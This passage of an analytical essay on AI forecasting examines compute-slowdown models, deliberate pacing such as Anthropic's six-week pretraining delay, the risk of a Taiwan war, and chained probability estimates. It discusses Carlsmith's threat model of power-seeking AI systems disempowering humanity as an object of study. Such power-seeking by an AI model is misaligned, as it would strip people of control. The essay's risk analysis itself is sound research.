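| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Whether war or recession breaks the condition | No, by choice |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | What counts as substantial; war and other accidental disruption | Not with the headline |
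| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | None for 2027; no action to slow down for 2028 | Whether the 2027 figure allows for a slowdown | Apparently, for 2027 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Science continues without major negative disruption | Whether AI regulation counts as disruption | No |
| METR's simple extrapolation | Time horizons keep growing exponentially | Compute and labour keep growing as before | No |
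| Metaculus and Manifold, combined, December 2025 | None, barring exceptions in the fine print | Catastrophes that leave nobody to settle the question | Yes, nearly |

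## How likely the usual assumptions are to fail, and what happens if they do

Most of these forecasts share three assumptions: investment in AI keeps growing, nobody deliberately slows development, and no major war interrupts it. How much each assumption matters depends on how likely it is to fail and how much delay that would cause. Researchers have modelled what happens to AI progress when investment slows. Forecasters have estimated the odds of a deliberate slowdown, and bettors have put odds on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The evidence is weakest on how long AI development would take to recover from a war.

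### From compute to time horizons

Investors influence AI progress mainly by paying for compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

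Y = F(A × C)

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore has the same effect as doubling the training compute. The second equation describes how research improves algorithms. Its only input is E, the compute that companies spend on experiments:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The growth rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. If algorithms improve faster than that for a while, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than companies add chips, and progress slows to the steady rate. At recent growth rates, half of any gap between the actual and steady rates of progress closes within months.

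Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon grows when A × C grows by 1%. If companies keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, the two equations combine into

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in the model γ must have been constant. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to compute's. If compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's doubling time goes from 7 months to 14.

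Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, each doubling of research compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.85. Roughly half of the gain comes from larger training runs and half from the better algorithms that researchers find by running more experiments. In the model, a shortage of chips therefore slows algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs. This is the model's most important claim, because people often treat better algorithms as a separate source of progress that would continue if money ran short.

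The historical trend alone cannot show that compute is the cause. Any two quantities that grow steadily for six years will have growth rates in a constant ratio, even if neither affects the other. So Whitfill and colleagues also looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line with the same slope for both families.

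Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, leaving the largest model with too little data. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%.

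That is decent support for the first equation, although it comes from only two families. It doesn't test the second equation, which accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown. The line also still bent slightly after the adjustment, and allowing for that bend lengthens the delay that Whitfill and colleagues project for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

### Slower investment is the likely case

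To estimate the effect of a realistic slowdown in compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending through 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute would grow about as fast as before until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would be able to do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

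The more demanding milestone slips further because a slowdown affects only the growth after it begins. If growth halved in January 2028, a milestone due before then would not slip, one due in January 2029 would be one year late, and one due in January 2033 would be five years late. AI reaches any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the growth needed for the 80% milestone would come after the slowdown.

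Some slowdown is likely, because compute can't keep growing at its past rate for long. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI that the training compute of leading models grows four to five times a year. Five more years at that rate would require 1,000 to 3,000 times as much compute. Cheaper chips would cover part of the cost, but companies would have to pay the rest, and they have already announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A forecaster who extends the old trend far into the 2030s assumes more growth than OpenAI was planning for in 2025, though the company may have raised its plans since then.

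A collapse in funding is harder to assess. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment drives AI progress in the short run, that investors are easily frightened, and that restarting would be difficult once momentum was lost. This is an opinion about market psychology, and wolajacy gives no probability for it. The model is also less useful here. Its second equation implies that researchers would keep improving algorithms on the chips they already had, but more and more slowly. The combined formula, taken literally, implies that the time horizon stops growing when compute does, but that formula describes the long run.

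### What happens if AI does the research

The seven-year delay is also conditional, because Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. This cannot happen in their model because experimental compute is the only input to research.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model. Based on estimates for OpenAI, it gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and assumes that staff numbers grow by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% when researchers are left out. Leaving them out therefore makes little difference, at least while labour grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI systems do the research, labour can grow much faster.

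Evidence from 2026 suggests that the usual assumptions have begun to fail. In the AI Futures Project's April update, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months for the time horizon. By those estimates, it was growing about 1.6 to 1.75 times as fast as on the seven-month trend. If the time horizon grows in proportion to growth in compute, compute growth must have sped up by the same factor. Otherwise, something else was contributing. The obvious candidate is AI itself, to which METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

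If compute growth halved while AI kept speeding up progress by the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimate, progress would continue at 85% of its historical pace. A seven-month doubling time would become about eight months, rather than the 14 months it would be without AI's help. This estimate overstates the pace in one respect, because the AI systems doing research also need chips and the shortage would slow them too. But the factor AI had reached by November 2026 will probably keep rising above 1.7, which would make progress faster than estimated.

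The projected delays are in when AI reaches a given time horizon, and AGI may not be delayed by the same amount. In August, Lifland and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. So a four-year delay in reaching one-month tasks doesn't justify adding four years to every AGI forecast.

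### A six-week delay that costs two or three days

Companies have already slowed AI development on purpose, so a forecast that assumed no slowdown at all has already failed. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says a security breach forced the company to pause its model training. By September, Anthropic had announced what Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called "temporary pace changes". Adler told Fortune (2026) they were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

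The clearest case came on November 30, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. No incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff away from advancing capabilities.

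Yet Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In that modelling, the pretraining run starts six weeks late but the rest of the company's research continues. Researchers keep testing ideas with existing models, and they can use the better methods when the run starts. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, six weeks of research makes each unit of training compute about 16% more effective, so the January model should be better than the November model would have been.

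Anthropic mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Losing two or three days out of 42 amounts to doing research 5–7% more slowly for that period, which is believable if the new model would have been only somewhat more useful than the current one. Lifland thinks the modelling slightly underestimates the delay. Moving 100 people to other work may well delay research more than the late start does, because it removes research labour instead of rescheduling a training run.

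*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's figure, since a company can lose its commercial lead through a six-week pause that hardly changes when the technology arrives. A commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, even two days may overestimate the delay.

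A shorter wait can have a larger effect if companies repeat it. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new model for research, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) had argued for slowing down so that safety work could keep up, and suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waiting period would not add that much time.

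Limiting compute would do more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research and that independent auditors check the figures. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

Whitfill and colleagues' model gives a rough check on this. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so the cap cuts research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If total compute grows four to five times a year, the company needs about a year to regain its earlier level of research compute, and its progress stays about a year behind after that. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since the 64% is only an example and the check leaves out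 AI labour.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) explains that a cap on AI R&D compute slows progress immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period come later. The effect of giving more compute to safety research also depends on where that compute comes from. In a model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company that takes the chips from customers reaches new capabilities on the same dates as before, but a company that takes them from capabilities research reaches them later. The same promise about safety spending could therefore slow one company's progress without slowing another's.

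### The odds of a longer slowdown

The best available estimate of the chance of a serious slowdown comes from a panel of Swift Centre forecasters. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that the panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by a year or more. TED-AI is AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Oscar calculated a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight from the panel's answers.

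The assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown" therefore has about an 81% chance of holding if "substantial" means a year, but only about an even chance if it means four months. Some of the forecasters thought existing safety measures might already guarantee a month's delay.

Oscar then added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which assume no more slowing than in the recent past. The median date for TED-AI became seven to nine months later. This shift is larger than the median delay because the few very long delays push many possible arrival dates beyond the old median.

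This calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely whether AI arrives early or late, which is probably wrong. Four forecasters on the panel gave a 25–30% chance that the US government would impose a delay of at least a month, and four gave 55–70%. The first group tended to expect AI sooner. Oscar also thinks governments are more likely to act if they have more time, although very fast progress would frighten them more. If Oscar is right, seven to nine months is too large a correction for someone who expects TED-AI in 2027 and too small for someone who expects it in 2032.

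So far, governments have done more to prepare for a slowdown than to impose one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps such as placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei's outline for a federal law would go further, letting the government block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk and letting an agency substantially lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait. If Congress passed such a law, the length of a slowdown would depend on an official's judgement, which is hard to forecast years ahead.

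States could act too. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules or weaken companies' existing liability for harm, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Mowshowitz considers the threat of lawsuits vital but not enough on its own. The Swift forecasters thought states more likely than the federal government to attempt a slowdown but less able to cause a long one. Federal action would need support from the president or two-thirds of both houses of Congress.

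In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects the United States to try to slow AI in the near future, but complains that nobody has worked out what this would involve. This fits the panel's forecasts of a high chance of some attempt and a much lower chance of a year's delay. Several forecasters thought a long slowdown would probably require government intervention, perhaps after AI had caused a catastrophe. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wanted a much longer delay, with superintelligence held back until 2040.

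China limits what a slowdown in the United States alone could achieve. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they stopped and Chinese companies continued, the Chinese companies would eventually reach the milestone first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lead in months understates the American advantage, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. On that view, Chinese developers would need much longer than a year to cover the remaining distance, and an American slowdown could delay the first such system by more than the present gap. Members of the Swift panel disagreed about how quickly China would catch up, which is a large part of why their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%.

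### War over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could break out for reasons unrelated to AI. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters have neglected this possibility. It cites China's military build-up, its specialised invasion barges and its army's reported aim of being ready for a conflict by 2027. It also suggests that Chinese leaders may see the next few years as their best opportunity, before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country.

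When the essay appeared, bettors on the prediction site Manifold gave about a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and about 37% before 2030. These figures date from before mid-2026, and no invasion has happened since, so the chance of one by the end of 2027 should now be somewhat lower. The essay's author, who claims no expertise on China, thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

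The two figures imply a 19% chance of invasion during 2028 and 2029 if none has happened before 2028, or about 10% a year. This is twice the 5% hazard used in section 1. If China does see a brief window of opportunity, the risk will fall once the window closes, so extending the 10% rate to 2050 would overstate the risk. But the Manifold questions probably don't count a blockade, which could also stop chip exports. The essay reports that other markets gave higher odds for more limited conflicts.

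Estimates of the damage differ widely. One report that the essay cites expects other chipmakers to need 20 months to catch up with Taiwan's TSMC. Another source expects world production of microprocessors to fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. If we treat each figure as a simple delay, a 37% chance of war adds an average of seven months to a later milestone on the first estimate and five and a half years on the second. Better estimates of how quickly other factories could replace Taiwan's would therefore improve AI forecasts more than better estimates of the chance of invasion.

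Neither figure applies to a milestone that is close. A war would stop the supply of new chips, but data centres in the United States would still have their installed chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a 20-month halt to compute growth eventually puts the time horizon about 20 months behind its old path, but the gap grows gradually because researchers keep improving algorithms.

The essay also predicts attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret government projects and little room for safety research if American or Chinese leaders come to see AI as decisive during the war. Such attacks would destroy existing compute, which could set back even a project close to success.

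### Which assumption moves dates most

The delays depend heavily on when the milestone would otherwise have arrived. The table applies the compute model to three dates. It leaves out any speed-up from AI labour, so the delays may be too long, especially those from halved compute growth.

| What goes wrong | Due end of 2027 | Due end of 2030 | Due end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth halves from January 2028 | No delay | 3 years | 8 years |
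| Companies cap capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About 1 year | About 1 year | About 1 year |
| No new chips for 20 months from January 2028, then growth resumes | No delay | Up to 20 months | About 20 months |

For forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the most important assumption is that no one deliberately slows AI development. Slower investment would come too late to affect their forecasts, and a war would leave most of the chips they are counting on in place. But a government or a group of companies could delay that date by a year by choosing to slow down.

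For forecasters who expect the milestone in the early 2030s, investment matters most. Even a 25% chance that compute growth halves in 2028 would add an average of nine months to a milestone due at the end of 2030. That is slightly more than the eight-month mean delay from the Swift panel or the seven months from the milder estimate of a Taiwan war, and the chance of a marked slowdown in compute is probably above 25%. The main reason to doubt this ranking is that AI labour might keep speeding up research without many more chips. Investment would then matter much less, and the decision to slow down would become the most important assumption for these forecasters too.

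Forecasts for dates around 2040 or later should not assume that compute will keep growing at its recent rate. A forecaster who models slower growth, as Lifland and Jurkovic did, has already dealt with the most predictable problem. Most of the remaining risk comes from war and politics, and if the 15-year estimate of lost chip production is even roughly right, that loss outweighs everything else.

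The order is different for Chinese developers. An American slowdown would not bind them, but they depend on foreign chips, including Taiwanese ones. Amodei supports three bills in Congress to restrict China's access further. A war would probably end American chip sales to China. According to the essay on Taiwan, however, China's own factories might keep running, and a negotiated settlement could even give China better access to Taiwanese production. Chip supply is therefore the first assumption to check in a forecast of when Chinese companies will reach a given level of AI.

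## Risk estimates built from chains of conditional probabilities

Published timelines mostly state their conditions beside the number, if they state them at all. Estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe often use conditions in the calculation itself. The forecaster breaks the catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies. For three steps, the formula is

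P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This is the chain rule of probability. It multiplies the conditional probabilities along a single branch, whereas the law of total probability in section 1 adds up branches. The chain rule is a theorem, so any error in such an estimate comes from the numbers or from routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

### Carlsmith's six premises

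In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that AI systems outside human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

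Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, to estimate the probability of each premise in the report. The table shows their median estimates next to Carlsmith's.

| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
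|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
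| 5. The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which AI seeks power but not all six premises hold. For instance, someone might build such an AI out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities changed.

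Small changes at each step make a large difference to the final probability. Six premises at 60% each give 5%, while six at 80% give 26%. When Carlsmith used low and then high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

The reviewers differed far more. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects their probabilities, which range from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). Ben Garfinkel gave 0.4%, Neel Nanda 9%, Eli Lifland 30% and Daniel Kokotajlo 65%. All of them had read the same careful argument, so the chain didn't settle the question, but it did show where they disagreed. For the third premise, for example, Thorstad gave 0.1%, Carlsmith 40% and Kokotajlo 75%.

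### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies the same method to a timeline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They took this to include physical work, and put the cost at under $25 an hour.

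| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
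| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Unlike most of the timelines in section 2, this estimate includes a probability for every major disruption, so readers can remove the disruptions from the calculation. The five technical steps alone give 1.1%, and the chance of avoiding all five disruptions is 38%. Over twenty years, that chance corresponds to a constant risk of just under 5% a year, about the same as the illustrative hazard in section 1.

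These are the chances that a disruption delays AGI beyond 2043, not the chances that one occurs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from a 10% chance of a severe depression over twenty years and assume that half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay, which leaves a 95% chance that no depression does so. They also raise the odds of war and regulation because of AI's progress. They argue that a country might lash out if its rival had just invented AGI, and that workers who feared for their jobs would demand that governments act.

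The essay invites sceptical readers to put in their own numbers and predicts that they will struggle to get above 10%. This is partly because anyone who accepts its estimates for all five disruption factors cannot get above 38%, even if they are certain that every technical step will succeed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Ten steps at 80% each give a joint probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A forecaster can be fairly confident in each step and still conclude that the outcome is unlikely. That conclusion is correct if each 80% is conditional on all the earlier steps. But a forecaster can easily assign 80% to the tenth step for the same vague reasons as to the first, without taking the earlier nine into account.

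Suppose a project has ten steps, and a forecaster thinks the technology is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each step has a 98% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 62% chance. Each step on its own then has an 80% chance. The chance that all ten succeed is ½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰, or 41%, nearly four times the 11% that comes from multiplying ten 80% chances together. The result is higher because the steps are positively correlated: an easy technology makes all of them more likely to succeed.

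The chain rule also gives 41% if the forecaster uses it properly. The first step gets 80%. Success there suggests that the technology is easy, so the second step gets 84%, and the figure rises to 97% by the tenth. The mistake is to use 80% for all ten steps, which gives about 11%. Steps can also be negatively correlated, as when progress in AI provokes a crackdown, and then the true answer is below 11%. If we know only that each step has an 80% chance by itself, the chance of all ten could be anything from zero to 80%.

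Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His account, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican nomination and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to less than 2%. Once Trump had passed four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chances at 74%. Silver had apparently not asked what Trump's chances would be if he had already passed four hurdles. According to Yudkowsky, people who build such chains are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability and forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome.

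Readers accused the 2043 essay of these errors in a long exchange below the online version. One critic thought it counted the same obstacle several times. The essay treats missing algorithms, insufficient computing power and slow learning as separate problems, and its authors cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence for all three. But any one of these problems could explain that slow progress, so it is poor evidence that AGI faces all of them.

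The critic also objected that some of the steps can compensate for one another. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and smarter AI can work with clumsier robots. Requiring each factor to reach its own target is like estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average. For numbers with a symmetrical distribution, that method gives 1 in 32, but the true chance is 1 in 2.

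Another critic argued that the war estimate wasn't properly conditional. It relied heavily on Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking, but that step in the chain assumes the world has already expanded chip production enormously, so Taiwan should matter much less. This critic also complained that the chain ignored events that could speed AI up, such as a race between states or an investment boom. Giving each of three such events a 5% chance of putting AGI back on track raised the final estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. Even a 1% chance each would raise it to about 3%.

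Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated both main objections in their essay and said they were "innocent of both sins". They had chosen steps broad enough to allow for many kinds of algorithm, and their 46% for chips and power would have been far lower if they had not assumed success at the earlier steps. Sanders added in the exchange that they had estimated computing needs as a wide range, which allowed for very efficient algorithms. The first critic conceded that the objection had been unfair to that part of the essay.

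Sanders conceded more on the other points. He agreed that they might have relied too much on today's distribution of chip production, and they accepted that including events that speed AI up would give much higher numbers. Their defence is therefore stronger against the charge of ignoring conditions than against that of ignoring other routes.

Sanders also remarked that uncertainty about the individual steps was what made the product so small. When steps share causes, uncertainty has the opposite effect. Someone who is unsure whether the technology is easy or hard should give more weight to the possibility that all the steps succeed together, as the 41% shows. The essay's technical estimates also now look too low. It gives the first two steps together a 24% chance by 2043, whereas Lifland and colleagues, in their November forecast, treat the automation of all white-collar work before 2028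 as a serious possibility. Robots and mass production may still take much longer.

Carlsmith's chain has a similar problem with shared causes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find power useful, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. If Thorstad is right, premises 3, 4 and 5 all become less likely. But premise 5 is conditional on power-seeking AI having already done a trillion dollars of damage, which would make the thesis much more plausible. A sceptic who applies the same doubt at full strength to all three premises therefore counts it three times.

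### Branches missing from the diagram

Experimental evidence suggests that people overlook missing routes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reprints a study first published in 1978. The study used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might fail to start. Experienced mechanics divided 100 imagined cases of a car that wouldn't start among the branches, which included a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". Some of the mechanics saw a tree with three of the main branches missing.

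Those mechanics should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", but both they and a group of college students were "quite insensitive" to what the diagram left out. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause more important when the diagram split it into two branches.

Later experiments found the same tendency. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, report that people don't fully transfer the probability of missing branches to the "all other" category. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* finds that expertise reduces the error but doesn't remove it. AI forecasters are probably more prone to it than the mechanics, who had seen hundreds of broken cars.

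A chain of conditional probabilities covers only one route to catastrophe, which makes it a single branch of a fault tree. The percentage point or two that Carlsmith adds for other power-seeking scenarios is therefore probably too small, and it doesn't cover catastrophes caused by people misusing AI that works as intended. In a review, Lifland estimated the probability of existential catastrophe at 30% by Carlsmith's route and 35–40% by any route involving AI.

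The effect of splitting a branch may also have influenced the 2043 essay, which lists disruption under five headings. If people react to lists of disruptions as they did to lists of car faults, they will judge disruption more likely when they see five headings than when they are asked a single question about whether anything will derail AGI. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI forecasts, though a test would cost little.

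### What a p(doom) figure conditions on

People in the field often compare their probabilities of an AI catastrophe, or "p(doom)", as if they all measured the same thing. Carlsmith's original numbers give a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, but 8% if APS systems become feasible, 25% if the first three premises hold, and 38% if an AI system has already done a trillion dollars of damage. All four figures come from the same set of estimates, and a journalist could report any of them.

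The most famous recent conditional claim of this kind is the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, and the book's argument adds the condition that the builders use methods and an understanding of AI close to today's. The title doesn't give a probability that anyone will build superintelligence. A reader who accepted the claim completely, but thought there was only a 20% chance of anyone building superintelligence in this way, would have a p(doom) of 20% from this source. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to keep the condition from being met by stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

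The condition about methods also limits what could prove the claim wrong. A harmless superintelligence built with ordinary 2025 methods would refute it, but one built using a much better way to control AI would not, because the builders would no longer be using methods like today's. A forecast based on the claim therefore needs an added probability that safety research will change the methods in time.

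In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares accepts that the risk is at least 5% but considers that number much too low. He gives an 85% chance that the first of these conditions is met, with APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying the two gives the 77% in his review. The 13-point gap between his conditional and unconditional estimates comes entirely from his doubt that the systems will be feasible by then.

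| Figure | What it assumes | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 5% by 2070 | Only power-seeking AI counts | Whether AI arrives, how safety research goes, how governments respond |
| Soares, 90% | APS systems become feasible by 2070 | Safety research and government responses |
| Superforecasters, 1% by 2070 | Only power-seeking AI counts | The same as Carlsmith |
| Superforecasters, 6% by 2200 | AGI exists by 2070; only out-of-control AGI counts | Safety research and government responses |
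| Yudkowsky and Soares, everyone dies | Someone builds superintelligence with methods close to today's | Nothing about whether anyone builds it |

The superforecasters' answers of 1% and 6% are consistent. The 6% answer assumes that AGI arrives, which they gave only a 40% chance of happening by 2070, and it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe to happen.

All of these figures allow for the possibility that governments act. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 and 40% for premise 5 already account for people noticing smaller accidents and responding with product recalls, new laws or international bans. If, for illustration, the two figures would be 85% and 60% without such responses, the total would double to 10%. A government needs this comparison to know how much its own action would reduce the risk. One critic of the 2043 essay wanted to leave regulation out of the chain for a related reason,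 which was to be able to tell people what will happen if nobody does anything.

### When steps help

Breaking an estimate into steps works well when each step has its own track record, but none of Carlsmith's premises has one. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman gives the example of a business estimating how many people will get through every stage between first contact and a sale. He reports that multiplying the rates for each stage does much better than guessing the total, because companies can estimate the individual rates.

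Breaking an estimate into steps also helps to locate a disagreement. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1% and Carlsmith's was 5%, yet the superforecasters were more pessimistic about the first three premises, which have a combined chance of 42% on their figures and 21% on his. For the last three, the figures are 0.5% and 25%. From the overall estimates alone, we might have guessed that the superforecasters expected AI to come later or to be easier to control. The steps show that the disagreement is almost entirely about what happens after dangerous systems exist, so further argument about timelines would do little to resolve it.

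The total from multiplying a chain of estimates may be unreliable. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer for all six together was 1%. This gap doesn't prove a bias, because the product of a group's medians need not equal its median overall answer. That explanation doesn't apply to Kokotajlo, a single forecaster whose six numbers multiply to 44%, well below his overall answer of 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and evidently didn't trust the product. Forecasters who publish a chain should also publish a direct estimate, so that readers can see such gaps.

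Using fewer steps does not fully solve the problem. Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but these numbers were chosen to be consistent with those for the original six premises. Carlsmith also warns that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. A long chain makes people notice them, which helps protect against the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

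The choice of which outcome to break into steps affects the estimate more than the number of steps does. Carlsmith lists the steps needed for a catastrophe, so ordinary caution about how likely each one is lowers the estimated risk. Soares thinks the chain should lead to survival instead, because humanity will need many things to go right, and Lifland made a similar criticism. With ten steps at 80% each, the chance of catastrophe is 11% if the chain leads to catastrophe and 89% if it leads to survival. A forecaster who writes both chains and gets answers this far apart can see that most of the result came from the choice of chain.

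## Conditional question trees

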